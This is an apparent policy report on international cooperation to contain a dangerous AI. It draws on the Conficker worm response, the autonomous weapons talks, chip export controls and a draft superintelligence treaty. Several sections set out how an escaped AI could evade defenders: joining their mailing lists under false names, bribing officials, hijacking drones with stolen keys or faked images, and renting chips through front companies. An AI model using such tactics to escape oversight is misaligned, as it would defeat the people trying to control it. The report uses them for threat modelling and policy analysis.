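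The core members already knew and trusted each other, so they could start quickly. But trust was harder to maintain as the mailing list grew from nine people to at least 300 in about two months. Rival companies quarrelled over publicity, and some members worried that the worm's author was reading their messages. In mid-March the members split into smaller groups, which helped with secrecy but made it hard for anyone to see the whole effort.

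### How an adapting opponent strains cooperation

The worm's creators could edit their program to generate 200 times as many addresses. To keep up, the defenders had to win over about a hundred more organisations, many under unfamiliar laws. If each registry was 99% likely to comply, the chance that all of them would comply fell from 0.92 with eight registries to 0.33 with 110. An opponent that can see who has joined the defence can move to places where nobody has joined yet.

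When a threat can adapt, defenders also have a reason to keep secrets from people whose help they need. Henderson's teams could publish their methods because doing so couldn't help the virus evade them. The Conficker group asked researchers to remove part of a paper about the worm before releasing it, but the group still had to tell hundreds of strangers which addresses to block.

The third difficulty is that the work may never end. Countries fighting smallpox could look forward to the day they could stop paying for vaccination. Registries blocking Conficker had no such date, because the worm's creators could return whenever the blocking lapsed. Some registries told the group that they would stop. The blocking may even have discouraged a permanent solution. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers left their customers' computers infected because the worm no longer seemed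 dangerous.

An adapting opponent can also bring defenders together, at least for a while. The mistakes in March upset the group but helped persuade it to approach the national registries. The registries' response is the best evidence in either case that cooperation can be fast and very broad, since eradicating smallpox took more than a decade of intensified work. But the registries gave up almost nothing, because hardly anyone wanted the meaningless addresses they blocked. Most robot makers and data-centre owners would lose business by shutting down machines, and a few weeks might not be enough to persuade them to do it.

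### What a capable AI would add

Conficker's main weakness was that it depended on its creators for instructions. An infected computer that couldn't reach them kept spreading the worm but couldn't do anything new. Each copy of a capable AI could make its own plans, so cutting its communications would make it harder for the copies to coordinate but wouldn't make any of them harmless. To cut every connection, defenders would have to shut down the internet, which would cut their own connections too.

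The AI could also adapt faster. Conficker went through five versions in about five months, and researchers usually understood each one within days or weeks. An AI might change its methods daily and test them against copies of the defenders' tools. Defenders could use AI to speed up their own analysis, but judges would still need time to issue orders, and registries would still need staff available to respond. The AI might also join the defenders' mailing list under a false name, or pay an official at the least cooperative registry to delay.

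Like the computers that Conficker infected, robots and other connected machines would be vulnerable if their owners didn't install security fixes. A fix for Windows existed before the worm did, but one security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked it in January 2009. If robot owners are equally slow, many machines could remain open to an AI even when manufacturers fix flaws promptly. Ignoring a compromised robot would also be less safe than ignoring a dormant worm on an office computer.

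The comparison with Conficker is weaker for large AI models because they need far more hardware. Conficker used so little of a computer's power that owners rarely noticed it, and its third major version rejected any update larger than 512 kilobytes. A one-terabyte model is about two million times that size and needs far more processing power than a home computer has. It could run in far fewer places, mostly data centres whose owners would see unexplained work on expensive chips and could switch them off. Containing it might therefore require fewer organisations than containing Conficker did, provided that they looked. An open-weight model small enough for a home computer could run in many more places, although it would probably be less capable.

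## The talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

Armies are building machines that can attack without human approval, and governments have spent more than a decade discussing whether to limit them. No other long negotiation has dealt with machines that use force on their own, so these talks are probably the best evidence of how far states would agree to limit embodied AI.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

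An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. After a person switches it on, its sensors look for anything that matches a stored description, such as the outline of a tank, and it attacks when it finds a match. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the weapon's users therefore probably won't know who or what it will hit, or when and where.

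Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on who chooses the target, so a sophisticated drone isn't autonomous if a distant pilot chooses it. Some autonomous weapons use no AI at all, as A News points out. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically.

Outsiders can't easily tell how many armies already let machines choose targets, because they seldom know what part a person played in a particular attack. Campaigners say armed drones have struck targets independently in a few conflicts but that armies haven't deployed such drones widely, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Drones with a human somewhere in control already do great harm. The UN blames them for 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), an NPR report.

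### How the talks reached 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members. It restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, through separate agreements, called protocols, on particular weapons such as mines. The members decide by consensus, so one member can block a proposal that the other 127 support. Because they can block proposals, the countries with the most weapons keep attending, and any rule the members adopt has at least those countries' formal acceptance.

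Informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014. A formal Group of Governmental Experts has met since 2017, according to Automated Decision Research's *Convergences in state positions on human control* (2023). In 2019 the members endorsed eleven non-binding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Their 2021 review conference ended without progress, and The Japan Times (2021) named Japan and the United States among the countries that had blocked binding measures.

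In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The members instead had the experts draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. Delegates also lost most of the first day of the members' 2024 annual meeting to an argument about the rules of procedure, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes.

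The experts adopted their elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the result as a text defining these weapons, while Human Rights Watch (2026) considers it "significantly watered down". Al-Monitor (2026) reports that a March draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". That phrase could mean that a soldier approves every shot, or that a commander chooses an area and a time limit and then leaves the weapon to work. This ambiguity is presumably why countries that disagree could accept it.

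### The review conference in Geneva

The members met again from 16 to 21 November 2026 for a review conference, which they hold every five years. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. Campaigners wanted those negotiations to finish within a year. The United States offered a five-year process leading to voluntary guidelines.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Before the conference, the Mexican newspaper Excélsior had reported in *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* that Russia was trying to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine there. Part of the delay had little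 to do with autonomous weapons. Any agreement on AI that needs every government's consent could be stalled by unrelated disputes in the same way.

The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak. At about half past four on Saturday morning, delegates reached a compromise under which the experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The verb probably mattered because a government that agrees to negotiate a treaty is expected to want one, whereas it can help elaborate a text and still insist that the text is only advice. Supporters of binding rules got a much shorter timetable than the American one, but any member can still block the result in 2028.

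Around 100 countries backed binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel led the opposition. China's position is less clear. Beijing says it would support a binding instrument once conditions are ripe, which a French researcher quoted in Excélsior calls calculated ambiguity.

Support had looked broader in New York three weeks earlier. On 29 October, 163 states in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution urging negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine countries abstained, including China. The vote a year earlier had been 156 to 5, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so a government gives up little by voting yes. More than 60 of the countries that could vote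 in New York also don't belong to the CCW. The number of supporters was not the obstacle in Geneva, so winning over another twenty small countries would not have changed the result there.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement", though she admitted that Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year. "The path to or possibility to have a legally binding instrument is still open," she said, according to A News. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the conference hadn't agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that the ICRC also argued that rules had become more urgent because AI systems were showing that they could act beyond the control of the people who develop,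 test or use them. Campaigners were harsher, and one called the deal a "nothing burger". A diplomat from a country that wants a treaty told Reuters the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse.

### Why the major powers object

The military case for autonomy is strong, especially for drones. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that can finish its attack alone doesn't need the link. Software can also react faster than a person, and one soldier could launch far more autonomous drones than he or she could pilot. A country at war would want these advantages whether or not its enemy had them. Countries such as Russia and Ukraine therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, and more trust between them wouldn't be enough to produce restraint.

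Opponents of a treaty also say that the existing law of war is adequate. It already requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. The United States has argued in earlier sessions that more accurate machines could spare civilians. A ban is also hard to define, because a broad one might cover missile defences that navies have relied on for decades, and a narrow one would be easy to design around.

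Supporters reply that existing law assumes someone can foresee what an attack will do. "You cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law," the Red Cross lawyer Georgia Hinds told NPR. The commander remains legally responsible, but a court may struggle to convict one who couldn't have known that the weapon would mistake a school bus for a troop carrier. The Red Cross therefore wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict, along with any that target people, and to restrict the rest. Its proposal would still allow most missile defences.

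The other worry is that autonomous weapons will spread. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even build some of them. A treaty between governments wouldn't stop someone from putting target-recognition software on a hobby drone, but it could reduce the number of finished weapons that armies sell, lose or leave on battlefields. Those are likely to be much more capable than homemade ones.

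### Why autonomy is hard to inspect

Instruments can recognise weapons-grade uranium, but a drone that waits for a pilot's approval may be physically identical to one that doesn't. The difference can be a menu setting, which the owner could change on every drone in a depot as soon as the inspectors left. Inspecting the software would raise the transparency-security trade-off again, in a severe form, because inspectors would learn how the weapon recognises its targets, which could help an enemy disguise its tanks.

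Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control suggests how serious this is. An army could probably make its drones autonomous within hours if it had the software ready, so λ, the chance that an attempt to cheat succeeds in each period, would be close to 1. The condition for deterring it then reduces to

S ≥ G − k,

where the rate of detection has dropped out, because there are almost no failed attempts for inspectors to detect. The agreement holds only if the reward for keeping it (S) is worth at least as much as the weapon (G), less the cost of making it (k). Even that may be optimistic, because the model assumes that everyone learns of a successful attempt, and an army could keep its software secret until a war.

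Governments could try to check the decisions to attack instead of the weapons. Each weapon might record who approved every attack, and the army could give an international body a digital fingerprint of the day's records, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. If another country later alleged an unlawful strike, the army would produce the records and the body would compare them with the fingerprint. This would protect secrets until a dispute arose and make the records hard to rewrite later, but it wouldn't prevent false entries on the day itself.

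It also would not show whether the operator had considered each target before approving it. If a system proposed 120 targets an hour, a single operator would have 30 seconds for each. The records would contain 120 human decisions even if the operator had pressed the button every time without looking.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

CCW members have banned a new weapon before. In October 1995 they agreed to a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. The United States was developing several such weapons, and a Chinese company was advertising one at arms fairs, but no army had used them widely. The United States dropped its opposition a few weeks before the agreement. The protocol has no inspectors, but it seems to have worked, since no army is known to have made blinding lasers a regular part of its arsenal.

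Armies gave up very little under that ban. They kept the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, and the protocol doesn't prohibit blinding that happens as a side effect of using them. They had other ways to stop an enemy soldier, and they didn't want their own troops blinded. Autonomy is much more useful to them than blinding lasers, and some autonomous weapons are already in service. The closest equivalent would be a narrow ban on autonomous weapons that target people, if armies came to think they could manage without those.

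In 1996 the CCW's members tightened their rules on landmines but couldn't agree to ban mines set off by a person's footstep. Canada then invited willing countries to negotiate a ban outside the CCW, without its consensus rule. They finished the text in less than a year, and 122 countries signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. More than 160 countries eventually joined, though not the United States, Russia or China, and members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines.

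The ban was weakest where members felt threatened by a country outside it. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia and said they might need mines to defend themselves. The treaty allows withdrawal on six months' notice but not during a war, so Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty doesn't provide for.

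Campaigners have named the General Assembly as another place to negotiate on autonomous weapons, and Reuters reports that some former military officials also think states should consider leaving the CCW's process. A hundred countries could probably write a strict treaty in the General Assembly within a year or two. The treaty might make autonomous weapons less respectable and harder to sell, as happened with mines. But the countries building the most advanced ones would probably stay out, and treaty members that border those countries might withdraw as soon as they expected an attack.

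### What a treaty would mean for a rogue AI

A treaty on autonomous weapons would bind commanders, but an AI that had broken into a weapon would have no reason to obey it. Protection against such an AI would depend on how armies made sure that a human approved each attack. If only a few lines of code enforced this requirement, an intruder who controlled the software could delete them. A separate firing circuit that a person had to operate by hand, and that the weapon's computer couldn't bypass, would be much safer.

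The main proposals would still allow remotely piloted drones. The pilot's approval arrives by radio, so an AI that stole the encryption keys could pose as the pilot. It might also trick the real pilot into approving an attack by showing false images. But defenders can jam a hijacked drone that depends on a radio link, while jamming might not affect one that can choose its own targets. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would keep drones that choose their own targets out of an AI's reach, at least in the countries that obeyed it.

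The treaty wouldn't cover civilian robots, which an AI would need more than missiles if it wanted to survive without people. But an AI could use weapons to threaten the people it depended on, so having fewer weapons it could hijack would make it easier for them to refuse its demands.

In twelve years of talks, the major military powers have not accepted binding limits on autonomous weapons, although the Red Cross, the pope and most of the world's governments have asked for them. That is discouraging for any plan to restrict useful civilian robots. It may be weaker evidence about whether those powers would cooperate against an AI taking over their weapons, because no army wants weapons that someone else controls. KPBS reports that the United States wouldn't accept binding rules in Geneva, but that same week its treasury secretary announced the understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement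 in military decisions. Armies could fit separate firing circuits and better protection against hijacking without giving up much speed or range, and each would benefit from doing so even if its rivals didn't.

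## Controls on AI chips

Any of the 128 countries in the talks on autonomous weapons can block an agreement. The United States needed far fewer partners when it began restricting China's access to AI chips in October 2022, because only a few countries make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them. The controls target a rival country rather than a rogue AI, but they are the most ambitious attempt so far to control AI through a chokepoint.

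### Why chips are easier to control than software

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute, meaning computing hardware and the processing it does. Hardware is the only one of these that officials can count and stop at a border, as they can with uranium. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, and a data centre that large is hard to hide because it needs so much electricity and cooling. Regulating AI through its hardware is called compute governance.

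Each stage of production depends on a few firms.

| Stage | Main firms | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States |
| Design software | Cadence, Synopsys | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea |
| The most advanced lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

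Lithography machines use light to print circuits onto silicon. ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the smallest circuits, according to MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy. Each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. High-bandwidth memory is stacked beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. All three suppliers of this memory have effectively sold out, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

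A chip has to pass through every stage of production, so blocking one stage can stop production even if the others continue. This is the reverse of the weakest-link problem. If the Netherlands withholds ASML's best machines, China has no other seller to turn to. Where several firms share a stage, as with memory, all of them have to refuse to supply China. The weakest-link problem does apply to finished chips, because they pass through distributors, server makers and data centres in dozens of countries, any of which might send them on to China.

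### From the first controls to the H200

The US rules of 7 October 2022 restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced chips. *A Seismic Shift*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls them the most expansive export controls in decades. The United States also claims authority over some foreign goods made with American technology, so the rules cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American tools.

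Taiwan's government said publicly that it would support enforcement. The Netherlands and Japan had to agree to restrict their own toolmakers, which could otherwise have taken the sales that American firms lost. The United States acted before they agreed. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* describes this as a gamble that succeeded in January 2023, when both countries joined. Some officials preferred to call the result an "understanding" because they hadn't settled all the details.

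Nvidia quickly adapted its chips to comply with US limits. The first limits applied to chips that were fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore designed the A800 and H800 for China, which calculated about as fast as the restricted chips but had slower connections, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. The US restricted those too in October 2023, and Nvidia then sold China the H20, which was also designed to comply. The US restricted the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, after which China restricted imports of it.

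In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell a stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. From January 2026 the Commerce Department reviewed each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included independent testing in the United States and a cap on sales to China of half the quantity sold to American customers. Chips passing through the United States also faced a 25% tariff.

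Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing wanted its companies to rely less on American technology and withheld permission for large-scale imports. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, a Reuters report carried by Republic World. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, or about 2% of its revenue. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, but gave no reason.

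### Rented chips and the rule of 16 November 2026

Until late 2026 the controls mostly governed where chips went, and did much less to restrict who used them over the internet. A Chinese company that couldn't buy the chips could often rent them from a data centre in Malaysia.

The Commerce Department released a rule on 16 November 2026 to close this gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data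 centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. Suppliers must also keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that files monthly reports. About 40 countries were already on the list, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

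Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Southeast Asia, is the best-known case of suspected leakage through the region. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors in about two years, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The company also rented much of its equipment to China's Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Nobody has proved that the missing processors went to China. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation but hasn't charged Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

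American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The Commerce Department didn't add it to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*, reports that four departments had wanted this for months, but the decision belonged to Commerce. Commerce acted only after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had admitted an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. American officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. One government took about two years to blacklist a company whose location it knew, which would be far too slow against an AI that could move within hours.

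### Making chips report where they are

Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported advanced chips have gone to a forbidden country. Acceptable methods could include inspections, company statements and signals from the chips themselves.

The signals could show roughly where a chip is by timing its answers. Data travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of Singapore and can't be in China. The chip must sign its answer with a built-in secret key, or another machine could reply in its place. A slow answer is weak evidence that a chip has been moved, because ordinary network delays can also cause one. A smuggler could disconnect the chip,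 but when it stopped answering, inspectors would at least know which customer to visit.

The American semiconductor industry's association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could meet them. On 30 November Nvidia announced that many of its foreign cloud customers would have to install software that can track the location of its processors.

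Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the annual defence bill. One of the related bills would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The other would press allies to tighten their controls on chipmaking equipment. None of the three was law yet, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

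The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill also allows "periodic" inspections, which might give cheaters time to move chips in or out. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice for this reason.

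### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that the chips smuggled to China through 2025 provide as much computing power as 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s. The median estimate is 660,000 H100s, which would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power but only about 3% of the world's.

Epoch estimates the size of the smuggling trade in two ways. The first uses evidence from outside China, where prosecutors and journalists have alleged that chips equal to almost 300,000 H100s were diverted or went missing. Epoch adjusts this figure for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators have probably detected about a quarter of the trade, but possibly as little as 10% or as much as 80%. The second uses evidence from inside China, multiplying the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each one sells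 and adding an allowance for private deals. The first method gives a median of 530,000 and the second gives 700,000.

Earlier estimates are lower than Epoch's but overlap with it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s if the sellers were telling the truth. It estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. These estimates support each other less than independent ones would, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method.

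Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the gap, but trading partners' records often disagree for ordinary reasons.

The largest prosecution involves employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors allege that they sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which sent most of them to China through brokers. According to the indictment, $510 million worth arrived in April and May 2025. A plea deal in a much smaller case covers about 1,800 chips. Prosecutors can reach smugglers in countries that cooperate, but selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so the final buyers face little risk of prosecution.

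### What a few suppliers achieved, and what it cost

China has found it much harder to make its own chips than to smuggle foreign ones. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their total computing power would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Feith cites another estimate that puts Huawei's output at 1% to 2% of America's.

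Memory is the main obstacle. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's expected supply of usable memory that year, it would reach only about 11%. These forecasts assume that the controls on foreign equipment hold, and they haven't always held. When analysts took apart Huawei's best chip of 2025, they found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea.

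A group of about five suppliers has held China, one of the world's largest economies, to a few per cent of its rival's chip production without a treaty or China's consent. This is strong evidence that controlling AI does not always require nearly every government. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* explains that some policymakers prefer such small groups because the older export-control bodies have trouble reaching consensus. The controls have been much less successful at denying China capable AI, since Chinese companies have trained strong models with the chips they could buy, rent or smuggle.

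Suppliers have lost sales. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia replied that other customers were waiting for the chips. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so a stricter policy would cost the Netherlands more than current policy has.

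The loss of trust is harder to measure, and probably matters more for containing an AI. Beijing promised countermeasures after the November rule. Four years of tightening controls give Chinese officials more reason to distrust an American proposal to limit AI, as the Soviet Union distrusted the Baruch Plan. In the assurance game, that suspicion lowers p. China's efforts to do without American chips also leave Washington with less to offer in a bargain. Still, the dispute over chips hasn't prevented agreements that require only small concessions. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule was due to take effect, and they reached their understanding on military AI.

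### Training a powerful AI and running one

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it did. Take a model with one trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each. (This is half the precision of the earlier one-terabyte example, and usually makes the model only slightly worse.) The model takes up

1,000,000,000,000 × 0.5 bytes = 500 gigabytes.

A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips, such as H100s, has 640 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to hold the whole model and leave 140 gigabytes for the text the model is processing. The server draws about 10 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply.

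The November rule's limit of about 750 chips would therefore seriously hinder training a leading model, but 750 chips could run 93 copies of this one. Epoch's median estimate is that 466,000 individual chips have been smuggled into China. If each had at least 80 gigabytes of memory, they could run about 58,000 copies. Smuggling on that scale may be tolerable if the aim is to keep a rival behind, but an escaped AI needs only one server to run.

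A single copy could do only a limited amount of work, however. Running thousands of copies, or training a better successor, would take enough hardware for people to notice. Controls on chips could therefore slow an escaped AI's growth even if they couldn't stop it from surviving.

The present rules would do little of this, because Washington wrote them with China in mind. The limit on rented computing depends on where the customer's parent company has its headquarters, so an AI that rented chips through a front company in Ohio wouldn't exceed it. A location check wouldn't catch the AI either, because the chips would be where they were supposed to be. The requirement to know one's customers could be more useful if data centres applied it to everyone who rented a server and asked which person was responsible for the work. The Biden administration introduced an export control on the parameters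 of some advanced models in January 2025, but nobody enforced it, and the November rule also repealed it.

That control didn't cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, in July 2025. That October, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. The gap may have changed since, and it may be larger than average on the hardest tasks. But if it is still only months, keeping a dangerous ability from the public depends on developers deciding not to publish models that have it, and controls on chips would delay its spread very little.

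### Is there a chokepoint for robots?

Some robot parts come from only a few places. Many countries make strong, compact motors, but these motors usually contain rare-earth magnets, about 90% of which are made in China. China also makes about three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries. Two Japanese companies, Nabtesco and Harmonic Drive Systems, have long led the market for the precision gears in robot joints, though Chinese competitors are catching up.

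Rare-earth magnets are the closest equivalent to advanced chips, but robots use a tiny share of them. If a humanoid needs 4 kg, 50,000 humanoids need 200 tonnes, or about 0.1% of the more than 200,000 tonnes produced worldwide each year. Most of the rest goes into products such as cars, wind turbines and household appliances. A government that wanted to keep magnets away from unauthorised robot makers would have to monitor all those buyers or accept shortages of many ordinary goods. Engineers can also build motors without rare earths if they accept more weight or less power. Batteries would be hard to control too, since a small robot factory could take them from electric scooters.

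Regulating China's few large humanoid makers would be easier, but it would not affect robots already sold, which can keep working without new magnets. Beijing might also have to do it at the request of the United States while the United States was restricting China's access to chips. So far the two countries have mainly used their chokepoints against each other. China began requiring export licences for rare-earth magnets in April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, and Elon Musk said later that month that the shortage was affecting Tesla's humanoid robot.

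## Draft agreements to halt or limit advanced AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) presents a draft treaty under which governments could stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would use the same chokepoints as American chip controls, which target China, but China would help run them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and think that superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction.

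The treaty would prevent a rogue superintelligence from existing, which is a different task from stopping one from controlling a robot. It is the most detailed account of what preventing one would require.

### Who would have to agree

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit others. The council would decide by consensus, and either country could veto the decisions of a technical body that would track chips, approve training runs and classify research. Other countries would join a treaty that only the council could amend.

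A halt by the United States and China alone would work only for a while. The team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next closest country would probably need a couple of years. A long halt would therefore need nearly every country that could build advanced AI, and the team expects the United States and China to get them to join. Generally, only members could buy AI chips. Taiwan makes most of the chips but couldn't easily sign as a state, so the team suggests copying the arrangement under which it accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the NPT.

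Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal needs unprecedented international cooperation. Most parts of the proposal do have precedents. Under the 1987 missile treaty, for example, inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving a factory. The team notes that a precedent shows governments can accept such a measure, but doesn't show that it would work for AI.

### The limits on training and chips

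The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Training a new model | Between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site |
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10^23 | Banned |
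| Keeping AI chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Register them and accept monitoring |

The ban would start below the amount of computation some companies had already used to train a model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model. Companies could keep running such models, but they couldn't train new ones that large unless the technical body granted an exception.

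The limits on training and on chips work together. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. Sixteen of them would then manage

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second.

At that speed they would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and almost five years to perform 10^24. Someone with 16 unregistered chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could therefore pass the first limit within a month but would need great patience to reach the ban. (The team's own figures are 7.3 days and two years, because it assumes faster, less precise arithmetic and 50% efficiency.)

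Better algorithms would steadily undo this protection. The team cites an estimate that the operations needed to train a model of a given ability fall by two-thirds each year. After four years, a model that once took 10^24 operations would take about 1.2 × 10^22, and the same 16 chips could train it in about 22 days. To stay equally strict, the chip limit would have to fall from 16 to about five after one year, and to less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor powerful home computers, which the team isn't sure they could do and thinks would be wrong anyway. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer design behind today's language models cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

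The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, ways to train a model across many small clusters, and improvements in AI chips or their manufacture. Research for a particular purpose, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. The team also suggests incentives, citing a centre founded in 1994 that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

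The team estimates that leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, and that only a few hundred people are probably critical to the most advanced work. Two large intelligence services could follow that many people. But millions have basic technical knowledge of AI, and the team admits that a few of them could explore a new approach on ordinary computers unnoticed. After a few years, the whole scheme would depend on the research ban, the part inspectors could check least well.

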